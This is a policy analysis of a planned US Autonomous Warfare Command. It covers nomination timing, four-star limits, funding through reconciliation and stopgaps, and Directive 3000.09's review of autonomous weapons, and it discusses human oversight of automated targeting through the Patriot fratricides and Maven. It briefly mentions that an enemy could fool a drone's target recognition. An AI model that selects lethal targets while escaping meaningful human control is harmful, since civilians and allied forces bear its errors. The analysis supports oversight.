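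A senator can hold up a nomination for reasons unrelated to the officer. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked more than 400 military promotions for most of the year over the Pentagon's abortion policy. A senator angry about the war with Iran, or about the Army returning its drone battalion in Europe to infantry work, could also block the drone commander's confirmation. But the Senate can confirm one officer despite a hold much more easily than 400.

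The longest delays have come before the Senate received a name. Trump fired Rudd's predecessor, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 and took until December to nominate a replacement. The Record's *Army officer with Indo-Pacific experience emerges as potential Cyber Command, NSA pick* describes the search as "drawn-out, chaotic" and reports that two earlier candidates had fallen through. Under the Biden administration, Army Futures Command, then the Army's modernisation headquarters, also waited nine months for a nominee after its first leader retired, according to Defense Daily's *After Nine Months, Army Nominates New Leader For Futures Command*. West and Strasiser were right to put a deadline on the choice, but their memo binds only the Pentagon and doesn't limit how long Trump can take.

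### Room for another four-star officer

Federal law, in Section 525 of Title 10, allows eight four-star officers in the Army, nine in the Air Force, six in the Navy and two each in the Marine Corps and Space Force, or 27 in total. These limits exclude officers in joint posts that the defense secretary has exempted, and he can exempt up to 232 posts for generals and admirals of all ranks. Commanding a combatant command is a joint job, so Hegseth can use one of those exemptions.

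If he has none to spare, the president can let one service exceed its four-star limit by lowering another's by one, for up to five officers at a time. Hegseth therefore doesn't need Congress to make room for the commander, although the service that gave up a place might complain.

Hegseth set the tighter limit himself. In May 2025 he ordered the active-duty force to cut a fifth of its four-star posts and a tenth of all generals and admirals (Copp, 2025, *Hegseth directs 20% cut to top military leadership positions*). At Quantico he raised the second cut to a fifth, and the services have until 1 January to comply, six days before the choice of commander is due.

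It is unclear how far the cut has progressed. ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a reduction that the services still have to complete. According to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026), Hegseth said that about one in five generals and admirals had already gone, through firings or cuts to positions. Firing a general leaves a vacancy that another officer can fill, so only abolishing or downgrading the post makes the top of the military smaller.

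In one such downgrade, the Air Force is reducing its command for Europe and Africa from four stars to three, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Commanders for AETC, Space Forces-Space Among 3-Star Nominees*. Hegseth could reasonably present the drone commander as a replacement for a post like that, and one new job hardly undermines a cut of about 160.

The cut may do more to limit the choice of candidates. Most new four-star officers come from the three-star ranks, and officers who have retired or lost their jobs are harder to consider. ABC News reported that some members of Congress called the latest round a "purge" that would take years to repair, so the nominee will probably be asked about it.

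### What experience the job calls for

The law favours officers who have worked across the services. Under the U.S. Code's section 164, *Commanders of combatant commands*, a combatant commander must hold the joint specialty, a qualification that officers earn through joint education and joint posts. The officer must also have completed a full tour in a joint post as a general or admiral. The president can waive both requirements if he decides that doing so is necessary in the national interest.

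In 2025 Trump waived similar requirements to make Dan Caine, a retired three-star general, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the Senate confirmed him. The lack of a joint tour would therefore not rule out a candidate Trump wanted, but it would give opponents an easy objection.

Neither requirement concerns drones, which is where the disagreement begins. In June, an official told reporters that the Senate committee's proposal for a robotics command called for someone who could quickly buy and integrate systems and move the force over to using them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. That seems to suit an acquisition officer, who knows contracts and factories. But an officer who has spent a career in one service's programme offices may never have held a qualifying joint post or commanded troops in combat.

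A commander from special operations or a regional headquarters would more easily pass the legal test and would know what units need in a fight. The other four-star commanders would probably also trust such a person more readily with forces in their regions. But this commander would rely on West's office for nearly everything to do with procurement. Officers whose main expertise is cheap attack drones are mostly too junior for either version of the job, because the US military has taken these weapons seriously for only a few years.

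The argument over Rudd was much the same. He had spent most of his career in special operations and joint commands, and Wyden objected that the NSA needed a director with experience in signals intelligence. Rudd told senators that he had used cyber intelligence as a commander and could rely on the expertise of the staff. Some former officials and China analysts also thought his time at Indo-Pacific Command was relevant. Most senators accepted this, but Rudd was taking over two organisations already staffed by specialists, while the first drone commander will have to recruit them.

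An operational commander with an acquisition officer as deputy looks like the better choice for the command that Hegseth described. West's office can already buy drones, and nobody in Project Agincourt has the rank to settle disputes with the services and regional commanders. If the command turns out to be mainly a supplier, the case for putting the acquisition officer in charge becomes stronger. Ideally, the Pentagon should decide before 7 January whether the command will be mainly a supplier, because choosing the officer first would largely settle that question by accident.

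The nominee may also face senators who doubt that the job should exist. Before choosing a combatant command, the committee considered creating a new military service or leaving the work to existing organisations. An official called the debate "very long, very spirited and very useful".

### What an interim head could do

An acting commander can run an established headquarters for a long time. William Hartman, a three-star general, led Cyber Command for almost a year after Haugh's removal. During that time the command supported the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command, engaged in war with Iran, gets new commander* (2026).

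Hartman took over a command that already had forces, a staff and missions. Until Trump creates AutoWarCom, an interim head would have none of these and could plan, recruit and negotiate, roughly as West and Strasiser do now. Once the command exists, Hegseth could put an acting commander in charge of its assigned forces. This officer would probably have three stars and would argue over people and money with four-star service chiefs, who would know the appointment was temporary.

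The lack of a commander would cause the most trouble with appointments. Under section 164, an officer can head a component command or join the combatant command's staff only if the combatant commander agrees. Hegseth can waive that requirement in the national interest. If the command has no permanent head by the summer, he will have to fill those posts himself or through an acting commander, and the senior team will already be in place when the first commander arrives. A nominee awaiting a vote can do little to influence those choices, because senators expect nominees not to act as though they were already confirmed.

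A combatant commander usually serves for about three years, so an officer who took over in October 2027 would normally still be in command when the next president took office in January 2029. The new president could remove the commander early, but would have to notify Congress within five days of the removal and give the reason. Congress added this requirement for combatant commanders in December 2025, eight months after Trump fired Haugh without a public explanation.

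## Paying for the command

The Pentagon asked Congress for about $74 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons in fiscal 2027. That sum isn't the command's budget, although some coverage of the Quantico speech mentioned the two together, including Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). The Pentagon published the request in April, five months before Hegseth announced the command. More than 70% of the money depended on a separate bill that Congress had not passed by 7 December.

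Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 and ends on 30 September 2027, the day before the command is due. It covers the start-up year, and the command's first year of operation falls in fiscal 2028. The Pentagon normally sends Congress its next budget request in February, so West has little time to get the command included.

### Three routes for the money

Most defence money comes from the yearly appropriations act, which divides it among accounts such as pay, operations, research and procurement. The act can cover costs that recur every year, so it is the natural source of funding for a headquarters. But it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and more than 18 months can pass between the Pentagon's first draft of its budget request and the president's signature on the act.

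A reconciliation bill is a budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Both chambers must first adopt the same budget resolution, which tells committees how much they may spend. In 2025 Republicans took about three months to go from the resolution to a law that gave the Pentagon some $153 billion. But the money was slow to reach contractors. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the department had committed only half of it almost a year later.

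Hegseth can also move money that Congress has already provided. Small shifts need no prior approval, but larger ones need approval from the defence committees of both chambers, which can take weeks or months. The annual spending law caps the total he can transfer and normally bars transfers for anything Congress has refused to fund, so if he asked for headquarters money and Congress refused, he could lose the option of transferring funds for it.

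Every transfer also takes money from another part of the budget. In June the House mostly backed White House moves to find $1.5 billion for the E-7 Wedgetail radar plane. It approved a shift of classified Air Force funds but blocked a withdrawal from the Navy, according to Novelly (2026), in *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*. Money for AutoWarCom would most likely come from the services whose cooperation it needs.

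### Where the $74 billion comes from

The slides in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) give the total as "over $74B", made up of $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) reaches nearly the same total by adding $54.0 billion for autonomous systems to $20.6 billion for defence against them. The $20.6 billion therefore covers different spending in each document, and anyone combining the two can easily count the same money twice.

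The table uses the *Overview*, which states how much of each amount was to come through reconciliation. The regular amounts are what remains.

| Purpose | Regular appropriations | Reconciliation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and other autonomous systems | $14.8 billion | $39.2 billion | $54.0 billion |
| Defence against drones | $6.2 billion | $14.4 billion | $20.6 billion |
| Total | $21.0 billion | $53.6 billion | $74.6 billion |

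Most of the money was to go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), whose successor now reports to West's office. The request included $54.6 billion for the group, which had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request was a 240-fold increase, but the Pentagon called it a "multi-year investment" and presumably did not expect the group to spend it all in 12 months.

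Only about $1 billion of the group's money was in the regular budget. The other $20 billion or so in that budget was mostly for the services and other offices. It included money for aircraft outside West's portfolio, such as the jet-powered drones meant to fly with fighters, so even full funding would not have put the whole $74 billion under his control.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts. This effort is far larger than the roughly $1 billion Drone Dominance Program, which shares its name and is already buying small drones.

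- **$16.9 billion** to buy unmanned systems and show manufacturers that demand will last
- **$14.4 billion** for defences against drones, including protection for more than 250 sites
- **$13.5 billion** for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of container platforms
- **$4.5 billion** for software that lets machines from different makers work together
- **$4.3 billion** for "force generation", which covers personnel, exercises, integration and upkeep

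### What the headquarters might cost

Only the $4.3 billion for force generation resembles the cost of running a command. That money was meant to produce operators, planners and commanders who can use autonomous systems. The Pentagon has not published a figure for the headquarters itself.

In a hypothetical example, a headquarters of 1,000 people costs $250,000 per person each year for pay, offices, secure networks and travel. The total is $250 million a year, about a third of 1% of the drone request. Some of that wouldn't be new spending, because the services already pay many of the people who would transfer.

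The type of money may cause more trouble than the amount. Civilian salaries, rent and travel normally come from operations accounts, but the Pentagon put the whole $53.6 billion in one research line. According to DefenseScoop (2026), an official defended this in April by saying that the group develops new capabilities within weeks instead of settling on one design. He said research money can buy equipment, though typically not "a large lot of one particular thing". His explanation suits a group that experiments, but not $16.9 billion of purchases meant to produce machines in large numbers.

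### The reconciliation bill

In late October, Myers reported that the money to start AutoWarCom was to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the second year in a row that the administration's defence request assumed such a bill. Senate appropriators had already questioned the bill's prospects in June (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*).

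Some of the opposition was about how to fund the command. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, supported the Senate committee's proposal for a drone command but objected to paying for defence through bills that the majority can pass alone. He wanted the money in the regular defence bill, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

Republicans were also divided. In July the House adopted a $95 billion budget resolution by two votes, with $60 billion for defence instead of the $350 billion the White House wanted. The drone request alone would have used nearly all of the defence money. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026).

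Democrats take control of Congress in January, which gives Republicans only a few weeks to pass a bill without them. Trump demanded the full $350 billion again on 12 November. Hegseth called the period before the new Congress "critically important" for the department's funding (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He said any smaller version would have to focus on the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the Pentagon's budget (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

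By the first weekend of December, Pentagon officials were discussing extra money for munitions in a stopgap bill instead. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that the department's comptroller put that need at $45 billion. The command now looks very unlikely to get start-up money through reconciliation, since Republicans would have to agree on a bill within weeks and then put drones ahead of replacing missiles used in a war.

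Losing this route may matter less for the headquarters than for the weapons, because a one-time sum is better suited to buying a large batch of drones than to paying staff every year. The Senate appropriators argued similarly that lasting progress in defence generally won't come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

### Regular spending and the stopgap

Senate appropriators offered DAWG much less through the regular budget. They moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into their annual bill, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the counter-drone body, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. House appropriators had backed DAWG's $1 billion regular request in June.

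The extra $3 billion is about 6% of what DAWG was to receive through reconciliation, but 13 times its entire 2026 budget. The committee spread the new drone money across the services to keep drones a priority for all of them. That conflicts with the idea of a single headquarters, although West can still direct much of the services' drone spending under Hegseth's June memo.

Congress had passed neither bill by 7 December. It has been funding the government through a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending at roughly the previous year's level. The House cleared the current resolution on 1 September (Marcia Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and it expires on 11 December.

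Another short-term funding extension is the most likely outcome. The administration has suggested one lasting until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Senate leaders want to combine the extension with other bills, possibly including the annual defence policy bill that could authorise a drone command. House leaders reportedly prefer to pass it separately, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*. If they fail to agree, a shutdown begins on Saturday, 12 December. Troops would keep working, but many civilian officials would stay at home, perhaps including some whom West needs for his talks with Congress.

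A stopgap is especially hard on new programmes because they have little or no previous funding to continue. It also usually bars the Pentagon from starting new projects or raising production rates. Funded at DAWG's 2026 rate, its successor would have about $113 million for the six months to 31 March, or less if any of the 2026 money came from reconciliation.

The Army's programme against small drones had $596 million in fiscal 2026, with $336 million from regular funding and $260 million from reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense. Stopgap spending bills do not extend reconciliation money, so under one the programme's yearly rate would fall to $336 million, about a third of the $994 million the Army requested for 2027.

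Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap funding bill. Newsroom America reports that the White House has asked for some, including for the Golden Dome missile defence project and a battleship. Press accounts of the list don't mention the drone command, but they don't cover every item. An exception for the command would cost little, but Congress might not grant it before deciding whether it wants the command.

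The same problem could return on the command's opening day. Congress rarely finishes the defence spending bill by 1 October, so AutoWarCom may well open under a stopgap based on fiscal 2027, a year in which it had no budget. Even $20 million for the headquarters in the 2027 act would help, because the next stopgap could continue that funding. West should probably request it before asking for billions more for weapons.

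### A separate line in the budget

Special Operations Command has its own category in the defence budget, Major Force Program 11, which Congress required in the 1980s. The Pentagon sorts its spending into about a dozen such programs, each for a broad purpose such as nuclear forces or research.

Program 11 pays for what only special operations forces need, such as specialised night-vision goggles and extra training, while the military services cover their salaries and standard equipment. The special operations commander controls the Program 11 money, so the Army can't spend it on other things, such as trucks.

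DAWG began inside Special Operations Command, partly because of that command's flexible buying powers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). But its $53.6 billion was not meant for Program 11. The first two digits of a research line's number identify its program, and DAWG's line begins with 06, for research and development. The Pentagon also listed the line under the defense secretary's office.

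The Senate committee's policy bill proposes a similar category for AutoWarCom, which would let Congress see what the command costs and how its spending changes from year to year. The category would also make it harder for a service to spend drone money on ships or tanks, but only if the commander also controlled the money. When the Pentagon created Program 12 for space about a decade ago, space spending became easier to add up, but the organisations that already held the money kept most of the decisions.

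The category would not itself add money, and a stopgap spending bill would restrict it like the rest of the budget. It would need a clear limit, as would the command's buying powers. It could cover the headquarters, joint training, experiments and long-range attack drones, while the services keep paying to replace crashed quadcopters from their own budgets.

### What could go ahead without new money

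Suppose Congress passes no reconciliation bill and keeps the Pentagon on stopgap funding, with the usual limits, until 30 September 2027. Suppose also that West borrows 150 people from existing staffs, which continue to pay them. If each person needs $40,000 for travel, computers and secure office space, the extra cost would be $6 million, which Hegseth could probably cover from his own office's operations budget.

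DAWG's successor has $225.9 million for the year, most of it already committed to existing work. It sets aside a tenth of the total for trials, enough for about 4,500 drones at $5,000 each. The Army lends a battalion and the Navy a few robot boats, and both keep paying for their crews, fuel and repairs. Trump can create the command and the Senate can confirm its commander without a new appropriation.

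AutoWarCom could then open on 1 October 2027 in borrowed offices, with a small staff, some assigned units and enough drones for an exercise, but it could not hire a permanent staff of 1,000 or order hundreds of thousands of drones. If the exercise used 150 drones a day, the stock would last 30 days.

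## Keeping human control over the weapons

None of the milestones that Vincent reports from the November memo concerns rules for the use of force. The Pentagon may still be working on such rules, since her list may be incomplete and the guidance due on 4 December could cover them. The main rules are also the responsibility of another part of the Pentagon, the office of the under secretary for policy, which oversees Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The directive dates from 2012, applies to every combatant command and would apply to the new one from its first day.

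The Pentagon is supposed to be rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the use of AI in national security. It gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September. No new version appears to be public, though the department could have issued one internally. The latest public text is still the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

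### What the directive requires

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, from semi-autonomous ones. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only what an operator has selected, even when software tracks the target, times the shot or steers the final approach. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular column of enemy tanks, but all tanks of a certain model don't count as a group. The same drone could therefore be semi-autonomous when sent after one column and autonomous when sent after any T-72 in the valley.

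Weapons of both types must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticizes the directive for not defining "appropriate". Some flexibility makes sense, since a crew facing 50 incoming missiles can't deliberate over each one. But the phrase will rarely stop an official who wants to approve a weapon.

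The policy is also more permissive than many people assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't do either. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had wrongly believed such weapons were banned.

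The main constraint is a senior review. Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three top officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The table applies the rules to invented examples.

| Weapon | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot steers into its target by video | Probably outside it, like other manually guided munitions | No |
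| Drone that flies the last 500 metres to a vehicle the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Interceptors that protect a staffed base from a drone swarm, with an operator able to stop them | Autonomous but exempt | No |
| The same base defences, set to fire at people | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for any vehicle of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes |

Most of the small drones the Pentagon is now buying probably belong in the first two rows. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

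The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing chapter or the legal review. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and doesn't require the department to announce them.

Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed in an interview before the 2023 revision that this was still true (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials have since repeatedly declined to name any weapon under review.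 The new command could be the first organisation to send more than a few designs through the process, so nobody knows whether it would take weeks or years.

### One drone's path through the review

Suppose West's office wants a drone that flies 40 kilometres, searches a five-by-five-kilometre area for truck-mounted rocket launchers, and attacks the first one it recognises. Enemy jamming will cut the radio link, so nobody can approve the attack or call it off.

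The drone counts as autonomous because its operator chooses an area and a type of vehicle, not a particular launcher or group of launchers. No exemption applies, because the drone attacks instead of defending a base. If West's office is unsure about the classification, it can ask a working group of officials from the policy, testing, legal and other offices.

For a smaller programme like this one, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. By then, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must have approved the design. They must verify that the drone will stay within its area and time limit, and that if it can't, it will break off or get instructions from an operator. This drone can't contact an operator, so it has to break off, perhaps by crashing into an empty field when its time runs out. The officials also check how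 the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, whether there is a realistic test plan, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The directive calls for realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, for example by parking decoys or hanging nets over the launchers. It is harder to measure how often the software misidentifies civilian vehicles as launchers. If testers show it 300 civilian lorries and it misidentifies none, they can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%.

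An error rate of 1% can still lead to many wrong attacks when civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. Suppose the software recognises 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of lorries. On a test range with ten of each, it would flag 9.5 launchers and 0.1 lorries on average, so about 1% of its attacks would be wrong. In a district with ten launchers and 990 lorries, it would flag 9.5 launchers and 9.9 lorries, so more than half of its attacks would hit civilians. The software is the same in both places, so a good score on a test range is weak evidence of how often its attacks would be wrong on a crowded road.

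Three officials must approve the drone before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition now replacing the one for research. They must verify that operators understand the drone's limits, that the final legal review is complete, that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves and that a plan exists for monitoring it in service. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes experiments, so a unit could fly 20 of these drones on a range without this approval but couldn't send them into battle.

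The drone needs both reviews again if a later change falls outside the original approval. Adding fuel trucks to the target list might do so, as might using the drone over a city instead of a desert. The combatant commander who uses the drone must also make sure that nobody modifies it to operate beyond what the officials approved.

That last rule could clash with Project Agincourt's plan to have engineers improve drones beside the units that fly them. For the infantry unit whose drones lose their video at two kilometres, an engineer could write software that completes an attack on a vehicle the pilot has already chosen, and the drone would remain semi-autonomous. But a well-meaning engineer could also, in an afternoon, write a version that looks for another vehicle if the first one disappears. That would make the drone autonomous, and three senior officials would have to approve what began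 as an ordinary update.

### Testing when the buyer is also the user

A command that both buys and uses drones would influence every point in this process that depends on judgement. Its staff would make the initial decision on whether a drone is semi-autonomous, without having to consult the working group. They would help choose the test conditions, and might favour an empty range because it is easier to book than a realistic mock town. They would also judge whether a software update differs "substantially" from the approved version. Even if nobody is acting in bad faith, a commander who needs the drone next month has a reason to choose the quicker answer each time.

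Combining the roles also has an advantage. A commander whose own troops will stand near the drones wants them to work, and will hear about a dangerous fault sooner than a buying office in Washington would. But this incentive is strongest for faults that hurt American troops or waste drones. The command may never find out that a drone hit a civilian vehicle 40 kilometres away.

Under the Senate's defence bill, the commander would be the main tester of robotic systems, and the Pentagon's independent testing office would be expected to ensure that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. But this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. After such a cut, the office could check a few large programmes but would have to rely on the command's own assessments for most of the others.

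Hegseth could, without a new law, put every drone that selects its own targets on the testing director's oversight list. Each drone's operational test plan would then need the director's approval. The testers would need enough staff to do the work and a right to see the raw trial data instead of a summary from the command.

The rewrite could also easily close a gap in the directive's list of weapon developers. The directive gives developers' duties to the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command. Other combatant commanders have only the duties of users. If the new command receives buying powers, the revised text should name it as a developer too. Leaving it out would suggest that the people planning the command and the people rewriting the policy had not coordinated.

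Deputy Secretary Feinberg is also in an awkward position. He can waive the senior review, and he chairs the board that oversees West's office. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in both approvals, sits on the same board. Senior officials often hold several roles, but here the people who would hear complaints about late drones could also shorten the process that caused the delay.

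### How people use automated advice

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot is an air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects and recommends whether to fire. It can also fire by itself in automatic mode.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile because its flight path fitted the criteria. The battery sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the battery's crew couldn't see the wider air picture that might have corrected the mistake. They believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

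British investigators blamed several failures: the criteria for classifying missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was working without its normal links. They also criticised the training, which had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Patriot crew formally had control because a person approved the shot, but they had almost no independent information that could have led them to disagree with the system.

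On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system had tracked his jet as an incoming ballistic missile. According to *Army of None*, a book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

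In a later review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for more operator control and better displays. It also noted that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's main phase, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. As with the lorries, even a very low error rate produces tragedies when almost everything the radar detects is friendly.

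The record of Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, is less clear. The department started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out vehicles and buildings in drone video. It has since become a system, built mainly by the software company Palantir, that combines many kinds of intelligence and proposes targets. American forces used it to help find targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024.

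Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven in an Army exercise could match a targeting staff of about 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The Army corps involved aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds for each one, not much longer than the Patriot crew in Kuwait had.

There is less evidence on accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has presumably improved since, but no one has published figures on how often people approve a wrong recommendation in combat. That rate matters more than the software's accuracy alone.

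Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure real control when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Iran had already raised questions about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. Those questions do not show that software chose the school, since old maps or human error can also cause a strike to hit the wrong building.

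Maven also exposes a limit of Directive 3000.09, which governs weapons but not software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That goes further than *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), which argues that the existing definitions need only an update. The wider definition fits the evidence from Kuwait better, because the human error there began with the computer's output to the crew. But reviewing every piece of software in the chain could overwhelm a process that had not handled a single weapon in its first decade.

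### The argument over more autonomy

Supporters of greater autonomy mostly cite jamming and speed. The former official in War on the Rocks argues that electronic warfare in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons necessary, since an enemy can cut the link to a remotely piloted drone. And no person can choose among dozens of incoming drones in a few seconds. Some officials also argue that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its rivals do, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026).

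Both main points are correct, but they justify less than supporters often claim. Senior review isn't required when a drone loses its link near the end of its flight and finishes an attack on a target a person has already chosen. Defending a base against a swarm, where speed matters most, is also exempt as long as an operator can step in. The cases that still need review are mostly long-range hunts for moving targets, like the rocket launchers described above. In those cases the military must choose between autonomy and not attacking, and the risk to civilians is also highest.

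Critics' first concern is mistakes. Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, told Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident. He added that an enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. For instance, an enemy who learned which shapes a drone looks for could make an allied convoy resemble them.

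Another objection is that it may be hard to hold anyone accountable for a mistaken attack. If the drone destroys a bread van, the officer who launched it can point to the officials' approval, the officials can point to the tests it passed, and the testers can say that nobody asked them to test it on such vehicles. The directive requires people who use these weapons to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, so an officer who sent the drone into a busy town could still be at fault. But investigators would need a record of what the drone's sensors detected and why the software attacked.

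Critics also worry about escalation. If a software error caused an American robot boat to fire on a Chinese ship, the Chinese government could not easily tell whether the attack had been ordered. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of governments and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned, mainly for ethical reasons.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Vice President JD Vance has called for keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to give service members the final decision on lethal force. Almost everyone accepts automatic defence against missiles, and hardly anyone in Washington publicly defends a weapon that nobody is responsible for. In practice, they disagree about how specific a person's decision has to be. A person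 who approves an area, a time limit and a type of vehicle is making a much less specific decision than one who approves a strike on a particular truck.

### Suppliers that limit the use of their models

AI companies entered the dispute through Project Maven. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, which shows that a company's management can abandon the limits it sets.

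The current conflict began on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions, including declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings, in March and April, reached different outcomes.

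The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and commanders, not suppliers, should decide how the military fights within the law. That is a strong argument against a company that could switch off software during a war, but a weaker one against a company that states its limits before signing, because the Pentagon can then buy from another supplier.

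NSPM-11 has since made the Pentagon's view government policy. Suppliers may not disable or degrade important systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The ban also covers material modifications, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum also directs the defense secretary to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy. Waivers can last up to a year.

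The dispute matters more to the new command's planning than to its drones, because a small attack drone usually carries a compact image-recognition program rather than a large language model like Claude. Planning staff may want large language models to sort intelligence, suggest targets or coordinate many drones at once. The developer often knows best where its model fails, but may hesitate to tell the command that a use is unsafe for fear of losing its contracts. West could reduce that risk by requiring suppliers to disclose known failures to the testers and protecting them from punishment when they do.

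### Limits in the defence bill

Both chambers put rules on military AI into their bills for the fiscal 2027 NDAA, but neither set is law. The Senate committee's version is more detailed and largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a Democratic bill whose stated policy is to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI where practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

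The Senate text would turn the directive's review process into law and ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). "Appropriate" is still vague, so the bill's list of required features, described by the Arms Control Association, is more useful. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it, and the weapon must keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The bill would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and from tracking or targeting people inside the United States.

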